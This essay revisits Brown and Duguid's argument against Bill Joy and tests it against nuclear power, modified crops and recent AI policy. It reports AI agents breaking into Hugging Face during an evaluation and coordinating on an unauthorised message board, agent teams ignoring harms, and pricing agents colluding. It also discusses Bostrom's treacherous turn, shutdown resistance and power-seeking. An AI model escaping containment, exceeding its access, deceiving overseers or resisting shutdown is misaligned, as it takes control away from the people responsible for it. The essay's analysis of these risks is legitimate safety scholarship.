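# John Seely Brown's social-shaping argument and today's AI risk debate

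## What Brown and Duguid argued against Bill Joy

In April 2000, Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned in the American technology press that new technology could destroy humanity. John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, replied there the same month that Joy had seen the technologies clearly but left out the society around them. Their reply is an early statement of a view now common in debates about artificial intelligence, that nobody can work out a technology's effects from its technical properties alone, because laws, markets, protest and professional habits also shape them.

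Joy (2000), in the *Wired* essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, warned about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building devices molecule by molecule). He argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials, large facilities and guarded knowledge. The new technologies would require only knowledge, so small groups and individuals could use them to cause mass destruction. These technologies could also copy themselves. An engineered microbe or molecular machine could go on multiplying, unlike a bomb, which goes off once. An intelligent robot, which Joy thought possible by 2030, could found a species that replaced humanity. Joy rejected defensive shields and escape into space as solutions and proposed "relinquishment": people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and give up some lines of research altogether.

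Brown and Duguid answered Joy twice. They published a short response, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), in the trade magazine *The Industry Standard*, and a longer one, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), as a chapter in Peter Denning's collection *The Invisible Future*. Both argue against technological determinism, the belief that a technology's own properties determine what it will do to society. Enthusiasts and alarmists share this belief, and it leads both into what Brown and Duguid call tunnel vision, which means forecasting from a technology alone and leaving out people and institutions. Brown's favourite example was *Wired*. In *Technology, Society, and the Future*, he told Gill (2001) that the magazine had promised trustworthy software butlers one month and world-destroying nanobots the next, and that both predictions "left society out". Brown and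 Duguid's argument has five premises, though they do not number them.

### 1. Forecasts made from technology alone skip steps

Brown and Duguid open the 2001 chapter with a forecast by R. M. Langer, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology. In *Collier's* in July 1940, Langer promised readers that uranium-235 would heat and light their homes from a household supply, that a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter would power their cars, and that the result would be a society without classes, cities or nations. Langer admitted that nobody had yet worked any of this out, but said that only "difficulties of detail" remained. Later forecasts were also wrong. A 1945 book predicted that carmakers would replace all 30 million registered American cars with atomic ones within a few years. Experts in 1974 expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but the country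 ended up with about 100.

Brown and Duguid criticise a habit of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", in which a forecaster treats every step after the first as trivial. They argue that Joy does this when he moves from genetic engineering to a "white plague", from simulations of molecular machines to machines out of control, and from a self-copying peptide to a robot species. They knew the simulations at first hand, because Ralph Merkle and Eric Drexler, two of nanotechnology's main proponents, had run them at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre. The simulations showed that such machines were possible in theory, but nobody had laid out how to get from there to a practical one.

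These arguments are a reason to doubt a forecast, but not a reason to believe the opposite one. Brown and Duguid partly concede this when they say that explosive growth does sometimes happen, as it did with the World Wide Web after the release of the Mosaic browser, and that forecasters rarely see it coming. Joy had also anticipated the objection, writing that the last step to a self-replicating technology need not be large or hard, and that the breakthrough could come as suddenly as the cloning of a mammal had.

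### 2. Technology and society co-evolve

Co-evolution is the process in which technology and society continually shape each other. Gunpowder, the printing press, the railway and the telegraph changed societies profoundly, and governments, courts, markets, professional networks and social movements moderated and redirected these technologies. Joy had complained that humanity was entering the 21st century with "no brakes". Brown and Duguid reply that his view was too narrow to include the social forces that slow or redirect a technology. Their main examples are nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which both met protest and regulation that their promoters had not foreseen.

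Brown and Duguid also give a smaller example, the prediction by many pundits that the internet would free workers from the office and turn them into independent entrepreneurs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that the number of self-employed people outside farming fell between 1994 and 1999, as the internet was spreading. It was the first five-year fall since 1960. Brown and Duguid acknowledge that the reasons are complicated, but the figures still count against predicting the future of work from the properties of a network.

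Society and technology can co-evolve even if one changes faster than the other. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart thought that technology was "erupting" while society fell behind. Brown and Duguid object in a footnote that this assumes technology has a logic independent of society. Yet Brown came close to Engelbart's worry in the interview with Gill, where he said that the accelerating speed of some advances meant people must "strive harder" to build the institutions that would "keep the co-evolution intact". This implies that people have to maintain the feedback between society and technology, and that it can fail.

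### 3. Replication depends on an environment that people can alter

Self-replication was the centre of Joy's case. Brown and Duguid barely touch on it in their 2000 article but answer it at length in their 2001 chapter. They argue that every replicator needs particular conditions, which people can change. A virus that kills its host too efficiently destroys the place where it reproduces. Human hosts can also organise against it, with hand-washing, sanitary codes and disease tracking. Computer users can do the same against software viruses and, as a last resort, can disconnect from the network or shut the machine down. Artificial replicators would depend even more on their surroundings because, as Merkle put it, they function only in "carefully controlled artificial environments".

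Brown and Duguid's example of out-of-control replication is the seaweed *Caulerpa taxifolia*, which had escaped from aquariums and was spreading off the coasts of France and California as they wrote. They observe that native seaweeds are "incapable of collective, corrective action", but people are capable of it and took such action in California. According to the California Water Boards' *Eradication of Destructive, Invasive, Non-native Seaweed Announced*, public agencies and local partners formed a team shortly after the first discovery in 2000. Divers searched two infested coastal inlets, covered the weed with plastic tarpaulins and put chlorine underneath. The state banned the sale and possession of the plant. In July 2006, after about $7 million of work, the team announced that both infestations were gone. Dawson, Hart and colleagues (2024), marine scientists from the campaign, still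 describe it as a globally significant success.

In the Mediterranean, by contrast, the weed spread for years. NEMESIS's *Species Regional Summary*, an entry in a database of marine invasions, dates the first sighting there to 1984, beside the aquarium in Monaco. By 1996 the weed had reached Spain and Croatia. On the French coast it kept expanding until 2007, then began to retreat for reasons that remain unclear. California's two outbreaks were small and in sheltered water, which helped, but the team there also credited its speed. Under the ordinary procedure, it would have waited for regulators to list the waters as polluted. They never did, because of resistance to the idea that a living organism could count as a pollutant, and the California Water Boards judge that waiting would probably have let the weed spread. So the premise holds in this case, provided someone acts early and outside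 the usual channels.

Brown and Duguid admit that altering an environment can also do harm. DDT destroyed the habitat of malarial mosquitoes and did lasting damage to other species.

### 4. Machines lack the learning and social life of a rival

Brown and Duguid relied mainly on a different argument against the threat of intelligent robots, which was that nobody was close to building one. They argued that software "bots" were good at gathering and sorting data but inept at judgement, discretion and tacit understanding, so they complemented people rather than competing with them. They also wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the common sense or language of a five-year-old. In the chapter, they added a poll from a robotics conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2000, where experts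 collectively gave the possibility that robots would "eventually displace human beings" a score of zero on a scale from zero to five.

Brown and Duguid's account of the state of the art rests on a theory that humans learn to speak, think and judge by living among other humans, and that a machine without a social existence lacks the source of those abilities. They concluded that artificial life would remain a metaphor for society, not a threat to it, at least until machines could take part in society's institutions. They wrote "will remain" in 2000 and softened it to "are likely to remain" a year later.

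This premise depends more than any other on when it was written. Language models have since made what Brown and Duguid wrote about conversation and learning out of date. That also weakens their argument about replication, because cutting off a replicator's environment is a much surer defence when the replicator cannot foresee the attempt.

### 5. Warnings provoke action that defeats them

A self-defeating warning, which Brown and Duguid call "self-unfulfilling", is a prophecy of disaster that fails because it moves people to prevent the disaster. Their 2000 article cites the economist Thomas Malthus and the novelist H. G. Wells as people who helped to avert what they feared by raising the alarm. The chapter discusses Malthus in more detail. He argued that population doubles every twenty-five years, while food supply grows only by the same amount in each period. After two centuries, or eight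 periods, there would be 2⁸ = 256 times as many people but only nine times as much food. Brown and Duguid point out that world population actually grew about sixfold and food production kept pace.

Malthus gives this premise little support. In *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, he wrote that population would outgrow food by a ratio of 256 to 9 if nothing checked it. He held that something always did, because population could never exceed what the food supply could sustain. In the first edition, of 1798, he asked readers to suppose "that the restraints to population were universally removed". A sixfold rise in population therefore doesn't refute any forecast he made. It even falls within the ninefold growth in food that he allowed for the sake of argument, though he thought growth on that scale was beyond any possible human exertion. By Brown and Duguid's own account, the better outcome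 came from rising farm productivity and the move to cities, where families had less reason to be large, and not from his warning.

Brown and Duguid's better example is J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the first atomic bomb and afterwards warned of the dangers of a nuclear age. But Joy tells the same history as a failure. Oppenheimer worked on a plan to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The proposal went to the United Nations in 1946 but was never adopted, and by 1955 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could deliver. The world escaped annihilation, but the warnings did not prevent the arms race. Joy was also impatient with colleagues who behaved "as if awareness of what could happen is response enough". Brown and Duguid agree with him on this, writing that society cannot ignore a prophecy just because earlier ones turned out wrong, and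 must do the work of proving it wrong.

### What they concluded

Brown and Duguid write that the connections between people, their surroundings and their technologies "do not guarantee humanity a secure future by any means" but offer its best hope of survival. They also limit their reassurance in time, saying only that for now, and probably for a good while, the steps needed to contain a threat would be easier than the steps from that threat to annihilation.

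Brown and Duguid end the 2000 article by thanking Joy for sounding the alarm but complaining that he had thought little about how to respond to it. In 2001 they proposed "radically new institutions" and argued that society should devote as much energy to these as it had to technology. They cite two precedents. The first, borrowed from the political scientist Robert Putnam, followed the upheavals of the late nineteenth century, when cars, telephones and electric power arrived together with mass migration into badly built cities. Americans responded by passing antitrust laws and founding bodies such as the NAACP and the League of Women Voters. The second is the regulators and campaign groups that followed the atomic bomb. They also see a safeguard already at work in biotechnology, where rival and cooperating laboratories watch one another, can trace a leak to its source and spread the knowledge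 needed to counter it.

In both precedents, however, society responded only after the harm had begun, when the cities were already sick and the bombs had already fallen. Joy feared that with self-replicating technologies, a society that does the right thing only at the end may act too late.

Brown and Duguid instead feared overreaction. They write that Malthus's extrapolations supplied a rationale for the repressive Poor Laws of the nineteenth century. His remedy also limited replication by changing an environment, since it was meant to make the lives of the poor so unbearable that they would have fewer children. An inflated technological threat could similarly persuade people that civil liberties are a luxury. This concern applies directly to Joy's plan, because he expected inspection of laboratories and computer networks to reduce privacy and freedom of action. Brown and Duguid also argue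 that overestimating threats can be as damaging as underestimating them. That is harder to accept when the threat is extinction, because people can repeal a repressive law, though sometimes only after generations, but cannot reverse an extinction. The comparison then depends on how probable extinction is, which the two sides were already arguing about.

### A weak reading and a strong one

Brown and Duguid make a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim, which they make throughout, is that society affects what technologies do. The strong claim is that society will act well enough, and early enough, to prevent catastrophe. They make it near the end, writing that society "will respond to the threat and head off disaster", but they preface this with "we hope and believe", which shows how much of the claim is faith.

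The weak claim needs only co-evolution, which forecasters overlook because of tunnel vision. The historical support is good. But the weak claim does not refute Joy, because he accepted it. He thought treaties could stop a technology, so he was not a strict determinist. Brown and Duguid present his remedy as principled individuals refusing to do dangerous work. Joy did ask scientists to take an ethical oath, but he also wanted verified agreements modeled on the treaties against biological and chemical weapons, with inspection on an unprecedented scale, and he did not believe it was too late to change course.

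The disagreement is over the strong claim, which requires all five premises. The steps that forecasters skip must be slow enough to leave time for a response. Replicators must depend on conditions that people still control, and machines must be unable to contest that control. Warnings must lead to action, and the action must be the right one. The claim also has a requirement that Brown and Duguid never state, which is that the first serious failure must leave enough of society intact to learn from it. Sanitary codes came after epidemics, and nuclear regulators came after bombs. Even the Californians who caught their seaweed early had sixteen years of damage in the Mediterranean to learn from.

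## Whether society has slowed nuclear power, modified crops and AI

A quarter of a century of evidence now exists on Brown and Duguid's own examples. It bears on two of the premises, that society reshapes a technology as it spreads and that warnings prompt action that keeps them from coming true. Each case raises four questions. Did something, such as a law or a protest, slow the technology? Did it do so in time? Did it address the danger itself? What was given up as a result?

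### Nuclear power

The United States has slightly fewer nuclear reactors now than the roughly 100 that Brown and Duguid counted. *U.S. nuclear industry*, by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), lists 94 operating reactors at 54 sites in March 2026, with an average age of about 44 years.

The 1974 forecast of 4,000 American plants, which they compare with that number, may be a misreading. Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* reproduces the US Atomic Energy Commission's projections from December 1974. For the year 2000, the Commission expected between 850 and 1,400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in the United States, and at most 3,950 gigawatts worldwide. A large reactor produces about one gigawatt, so the figure of 4,000 looks like the upper estimate for the world. There is still a large gap after this correction, because the American projection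 was nine to fourteen times today's capacity of 98 gigawatts.

These forecasters had considered social factors, so the tunnel vision that Brown and Duguid blamed for such errors does not explain theirs. Goodman and Krymm named licensing, public attitudes, financing and government commitment as constraints on growth, but admitted that they could not quantify several of them. With no method for estimating how much society mattered, they still projected 3,600 gigawatts worldwide in their reference case.

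Something clearly slowed nuclear power, but it is harder to say what. Financial problems came early. By the end of September 1974, more than four years before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American utilities had deferred 70 reactors they had already ordered and cancelled nine more, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Inflation had made capital hard to raise, and utilities expected to sell less electricity than they had forecast.

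Construction costs then rose steeply. Brown and Duguid (2000) recall that people in the 1950s had expected innovation to make nuclear plants smaller and cheaper. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled with each doubling of total capacity. Costs rose even among plants of the same standard design. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering services, site supervision and temporary buildings.

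Regulation accounts for part of that increase, but estimates of its share differ. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) cites historical cost reports that traced most of the rise in those years to "accountability type requirements", including regulatory reviews, inspection and testing. Eash-Gates and colleagues tracked the cost of one component, the containment building that keeps radioactive material in during an accident, from 1976 to 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety staff interrupting work on site. The rest came from redesign, which also had safety aims, and from falling productivity. Missing tools, overcrowded work areas and clashing schedules left some crews idle for much of the day. The containment building made up only 3–4% of a plant's cost in the early years, so the 30% figure cannot be applied to whole plants.

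The effects of cost and regulation are therefore hard to separate, and the effect of protest is even harder to isolate because it worked partly through regulation. This does not weaken the second premise, since Brown and Duguid counted markets and "fiscal constraints" among the forces that shape a technology. But it makes nuclear power a less reassuring precedent, because a technology that became cheaper as it spread would avoid much of the pressure that stopped reactor building.

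Public fear did add to that pressure after the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine melted down in 1986. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, found that the growth of nuclear power fell at once and did not recover, mostly in democracies. They also found that rival industries played a part. In the United States, campaign donations from fossil-fuel companies became strongly associated with votes against nuclear power only after the accident. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by the miners' unions became much more likely to speak against it. Brown and Duguid had mentioned coal and gas interests in passing. If those interests caused much of the slowdown, it is weak evidence that society weighs a danger and responds in proportion.

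The slowdown was also a poor way to reduce the danger. Fewer new reactors meant fewer chances of a meltdown, but Makarin and colleagues found that democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement, and that these reactors were more likely to have accidents. They estimate that people worldwide lost 318 million years of life to the extra air pollution from fossil fuels, though they warn against taking that figure literally and could not put a value on the meltdowns that may have been avoided. After the Chernobyl accident, engineers took a narrower and more direct approach by studying and upgrading every remaining reactor of the same type, though this came too late to protect the people around Chernobyl.

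Governments can also loosen restrictions on a technology. In May 2025 President Trump signed executive orders that aim for 400 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity by 2050, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Performance Report*. It is doubtful whether construction will follow. In *Small modular reactors and microreactors under development in the United States* (2026), the EIA still lists high capital costs and lengthy licensing as limits on expansion, and its baseline projection shows capacity roughly flat to 2050.

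### Nuclear weapons

The nuclear danger Joy had in mind was the bomb. Arms-control treaties reduced that danger directly by shrinking the arsenals, which a shortage of power stations did not do, but only after decades of arms racing. In *New START on the Brink*, Liang and Kimball (2026) credit a series of agreements between Washington and Moscow with the dramatic cuts since the end of the Cold War.

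New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic weapons. No binding limit now applies to either arsenal, for the first time in decades, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). Russia had offered to respect the central limits for another year. Trump declined, according to the association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), and his administration wants talks that include China. In February 2026 the association saw no active negotiations, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* cited reports that the two governments had agreed to keep talking and to develop a successor.

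Brown and Duguid cited the institutions of the atomic age as a precedent for what society can build. Such institutions need renewing for as long as the danger lasts, but New START ended while the danger from nuclear weapons remained.

### Modified crops

In the 2001 chapter, Brown and Duguid quoted a supporter of genetic modification who had just told the *New York Times* that food biotechnology "is dead". They wrote that there was no clear consensus about its future, but the evidence they collected was bleak for the industry. Protesters in India were attacking seed companies, and Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds. Licensing StarLink, an engineered maize, had earned its maker less than $1 million, while dealing with contaminated crops was costing the firm hundreds of millions.

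It was too early to write off modified crops. Farmers planted 44.2 million hectares of them in 2000 and 52.6 million in 2001, a rise of 19% in the year of the quotation, according to ISAAA (2020), a nonprofit that promotes agricultural biotechnology. Between 1996 and 2018 the area shrank in only one year. By 2024 it had reached 218.7 million hectares in 31 countries, according to ISAAA data quoted in Human Progress' *The Global Proliferation of GM Crops*. AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data* reports a separate count by the firm AgbioInvestor, which put the area at 216 million hectares in 2025, a record in the firm's own series.

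Europe is the exception, because resistance there has kept modified crops out of most fields, though not out of animal feed. The European Union allows farmers to grow only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize called MON810, and Spain has about 95% of the area, Guerrero (2025) reports in *Spain*. By the end of 2015, 18 member states had had their territory excluded from the maize's authorisation, according to Inf'OGM, a French group that monitors the technology. In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) cleared four modified crops to be imported for food and animal feed, but not to be grown.

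Even the restrictions on modified crops are loosening. The EU brought in new rules in July 2026, which will apply from July 2028, according to the European Commission. They cover plants that breeders make by altering the plant's own genes at chosen points or by adding genes from plants it could cross with. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) divides these plants into two categories. Plants with a few changes that conventional breeding could also have produced are exempt from most of the old law, unless the change makes them tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide. Plants with more extensive changes stay under the strict rules, and member states may still ban their cultivation. The exemption will take effect ten years after the European Court of Justice put new gene-editing techniques under the older law in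 July 2018.

Brown and Duguid's general point holds up well for modified crops. Nobody could have predicted from the biology alone that the same maize would spread across the Americas but not into France. But society slowed the planting and consumption of crops, while Joy feared an engineered microbe that spreads from person to person. Brown and Duguid moved quickly from crops to the whole field when they concluded from the seed companies' troubles that genetic engineering was "no longer unbridled". Boycotting maize does not constrain a laboratory that makes a pathogen. The countries that planted freely also did not suffer a disaster on the scale Joy described, so Europe's restrictions cannot be credited with preventing one.

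### Nanotechnology

The self-replicating molecular machines that Joy feared never arrived. This supports Brown and Duguid's first premise, because they had called the technology "almost wholly on the drawing board", but it is no evidence for their premises about society. The Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler founded, wrote research guidelines modelled on those for genetic engineering, and Brown and Duguid cited them as a sign of responsible planning. But there was never a self-replicating machine for the guidelines to restrain, so nanotechnology does not count as a success for institutions.

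### AI warnings and responses

AI is already in use, and people are already warning about its risks. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor its rival OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Coxon's role resembles the one Brown and Duguid gave Oppenheimer, the insider whose alarm moves society to act.

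The firmest government action, however, came three months before the resignation. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned nineteen days later, on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI at first limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (*Lawfare*, October 2026) concludes that the United States now licenses models in practice. Outsiders have little way of judging what danger the withdrawal addressed, because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early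 November, according to *The Information* (November 2026).

The European Union has strengthened some of its controls on AI and delayed others. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (The Next Web, August 2026). A few days earlier, an amendment to the same law postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment also banned apps that generate fake nude images, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Legislators therefore acted fastest on a harm that already had victims. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the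 Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within the month.

Opponents of the AI companies have also gone to court. On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued five developers in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to *Claims Journal* (November 2026). Four days later, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in by its AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, according to the *Los Angeles Times* (November 2026). Chatbot subscribers, by contrast, alleged in a September suit that AI leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press (September 2026). Brown and Duguid treated courts and markets as sources of restraint, but in this case a law that protects market competition may obstruct restraint. Development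 has continued while the cases are pending.

In the November midterm elections the Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they take over in January 2027. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis in *Transformer* (November 2026), AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local contests, but strong AI legislation had become much more likely. A bill would still need Trump's signature, and the elections have not yet changed any law.

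On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show adequate safeguards before it passes each limit. They proposed to measure ability by how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web (November 2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Of all these responses, OpenAI's proposal comes closest to Joy's idea of relinquishment because it would restrain capability itself, but it also has the least force because it doesn't bind anyone yet.

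Companies kept releasing frontier models throughout. By December OpenAI's strongest public model was GPT-6.2 Astra, much stronger than GPT-5.6, whose release it had limited in the summer. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights, the numbers that make it work, in November. Anyone can copy published weights, so a government could not later withdraw the model the way the Commerce Department withdrew Anthropic's.

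So society has put some brakes on AI, which is enough to support the weak claim. These brakes have delayed or narrowed particular releases, and the only one to take a frontier model off the market lasted less than three weeks. Most apply at the point of release or sale, which is too late for cases like the agents that broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation inside OpenAI. The direct costs look small so far compared with those of the nuclear slowdown, partly because the brakes have stopped so little.

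### The selection problem

Humanity's survival of every technology it has invented is weak evidence for the strong claim. If a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so any history people can read would show survival whether the risks had been small or large.

Humanity's survival since 1945 is weak evidence that the risk of a nuclear war ending humanity is low. Suppose that risk has been either 1% or 10% per decade. The chance of surviving eight decades is 0.99⁸, or about 92%, if the risk is 1%, and 0.9⁸, or about 43%, if it is 10%. Observers on another planet, who would have been there to see either outcome, should only about double their odds in favor of the lower risk (0.92 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 2.1). The shift may be even smaller for people on Earth, because they could only have found themselves among the survivors. Philosophers disagree about whether one's own existence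 counts as evidence in such a case, and on some views the shift disappears.

The problem affects nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI that escapes human control, the dangers for which the strong claim matters most. It hardly affects the record of nuclear power stations or modified maize, because their failures leave many witnesses.

Smaller disasters and near misses are better evidence, because people survive to study them. Researchers can count reactor meltdowns and laboratory leaks, and check whether the rate falls after a reform. They cannot directly observe how often such an accident would lead to human extinction, so they have to estimate that from how the accident unfolded and what stopped it. A run of near misses can therefore be a reason for alarm even if they all ended well. For AI, the useful things to record are how often systems get out of the environments built to contain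 them, how long people take to notice, and whether a safeguard or luck ended each incident.

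## Why Bostrom and Yudkowsky think institutions would fail against superintelligence

Brown and Duguid proposed a test for their fourth premise, that machines lack the learning and social life of a rival. They wrote that artificial life would probably remain a metaphor for society rather than a threat to it until machines could perform ten social acts "among themselves". The list was playful, but its serious point was that a society uses such acts to shape its future and respond to surprises. AI systems now work in teams, so the list can serve as a real test.

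### The ten social acts

AI systems have clearly done three of the ten: held debates, reached agreements and survived committee meetings. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had copies of a language model criticise one another's answers over several rounds, which made the final answers more accurate. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had one AI manager and eight AI programmers write software together. In some versions all nine shared a group chat, and in others a reviewer had to approve each piece of work. The teams got through these procedures and delivered the software.

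Systems have partly done four more. They take classes in the sense that developers train one model on another's output, though people arrange the training. They have helped design a laboratory's work. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (Swanson, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one agent acted as head of a laboratory, chose specialist agents and held meetings with them. The team designed antibody fragments, which people then made and tested. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found something like a cartel in a simulated market, where pricing agents kept prices above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude. Software can also sing every part in a choir, but a single program doing so is hardly a group.

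The other three are joining a union, passing a law and summoning a constitutional convention, which AI systems have not done because they lack the legal standing. These acts also matter least to the danger, since a group can do a great deal of harm without legal recognition. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents coordinated for several days on an unauthorised message board during the July break-in at Hugging Face.

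Working together did not give the agents better judgement. In one task, Srinivasan and colleagues had agents write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between saving more lives and spending less. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview model worked in teams, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than when it worked alone. With the weaker Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. On another task, Mythos Preview had the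 smallest gap of the five models, so nobody can predict a team's behaviour from how capable its members are.

Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents kept to their own assignments, tested the whole program less often, and were more likely to ignore harms or explain them away. Group chat and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety standard and give one agent the authority to enforce it. Because this arrangement is a small institution, its success supports Brown and Duguid's faith in institutions. But they had also traced human judgement to social life, and here a social setting made the agents' judgement worse.

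### From zero to a majority for slowing down

Robotics experts at the Humanoids 2000 conference gave robots displacing humans a score of zero, but this was a rating, not a probability, so it cannot be compared directly with later surveys. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% across 1,321 answers. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures.

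In the newest survey of AI researchers, more than half favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, as Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. However, a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, so these figures are weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

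Brown and Duguid could not draw the same reassurance from expert opinion today. That does not prove the roboticists of 2000 wrong, since robots have not displaced the human species.

### The case for existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Their arguments challenge Brown and Duguid's premises.

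In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) argues that a system could in principle be extremely intelligent and still pursue almost any goal, including a trivial one. Human abilities would therefore not guarantee that a machine had human values, though someone who thinks that judgement comes from living among people might expect them to. Bostrom's claim is about what is possible and does not show which goals real systems will have.

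Yudkowsky and Nate Soares try to fill that gap in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They point out that engineers train an AI rather than design it. Engineers adjust billions of internal numbers until the system's outputs score well, but they cannot tell from those numbers what it will pursue in new circumstances. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected humans for having offspring, yet humans invented contraception. If the comparison holds, it weakens the premise that society and technology shape each other. Laws and customers can change what a company trains its AI to do, but this may change only how the system behaves while people are checking. Critics answer that engineers, unlike evolution, can test a system and retrain it.

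Bostrom next argues that most goals would give a capable system reasons to preserve itself and gain resources, because it could achieve little if someone switched it off or denied it resources. This threatens the premise that people can control a replicator by changing its environment. Unlike a virus, which does not resist hand-washing, a system with plans of its own would have a reason to resist a shutdown. The strength of that reason depends on the system, and one that only carries out short, limited tasks has little to gain from continuing to run after they end.

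A capable system might also behave well until it was strong enough to win, which Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn". Brown and Duguid's fifth premise was that warnings lead people to act in time to prevent the predicted harm, but a treacherous turn would deprive people of the warning. Bostrom imagines years in which weak systems cause accidents and smarter ones cause fewer. Regulators and companies learn from experience that smarter AI is safer, which is true until a system can plan around them. On the other hand, systems that are only moderately good at deception should get caught, and the Hugging Face break-in shows that serious failures do come to light. But if developers respond by training away each failure they find, they may also be selecting for systems whose failures they can't detect.

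Bostrom explained in *Existential Risks* (2002) that societies manage most dangers by trial and error, but that with an existential risk "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to AI. They argue that engineers can experiment on weak systems as often as they like, but their methods have to work the first time on a system that could kill everyone, and that system will differ from all the earlier ones. They compare this to launching a space probe, which nobody can repair afterwards. The strong claim holds only if society survives its first serious failure, a condition Brown and Duguid never stated.

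The argument has many steps, and Joy's critics had complained about forecasters who hurry over steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith estimated a probability for each one. He gave a 65% chance that people could build the relevant systems by 2070, 80% that they would have strong incentives to do so, 40% that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, 65% that some systems would then seek power in harmful ways, 40% that this would grow until humanity lost control, and 95% that the loss would be an existential catastrophe. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and multiplying them gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Yudkowsky objects to this method because people who split a conclusion into many stages tend to give each stage too low a probability. The objection is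 fair but does not justify the near-certainty in his book's title, though even a 5% chance of extinction would not be reassuring.

### The seaweed example in reverse

Brown and Duguid gave the seaweed *Caulerpa taxifolia* as an example of rampant replication. Its spread depended on suitable waters and on native seaweeds that could not act together against it. The Californians who eradicated it knew what it had done in the Mediterranean and could organise a team of divers.

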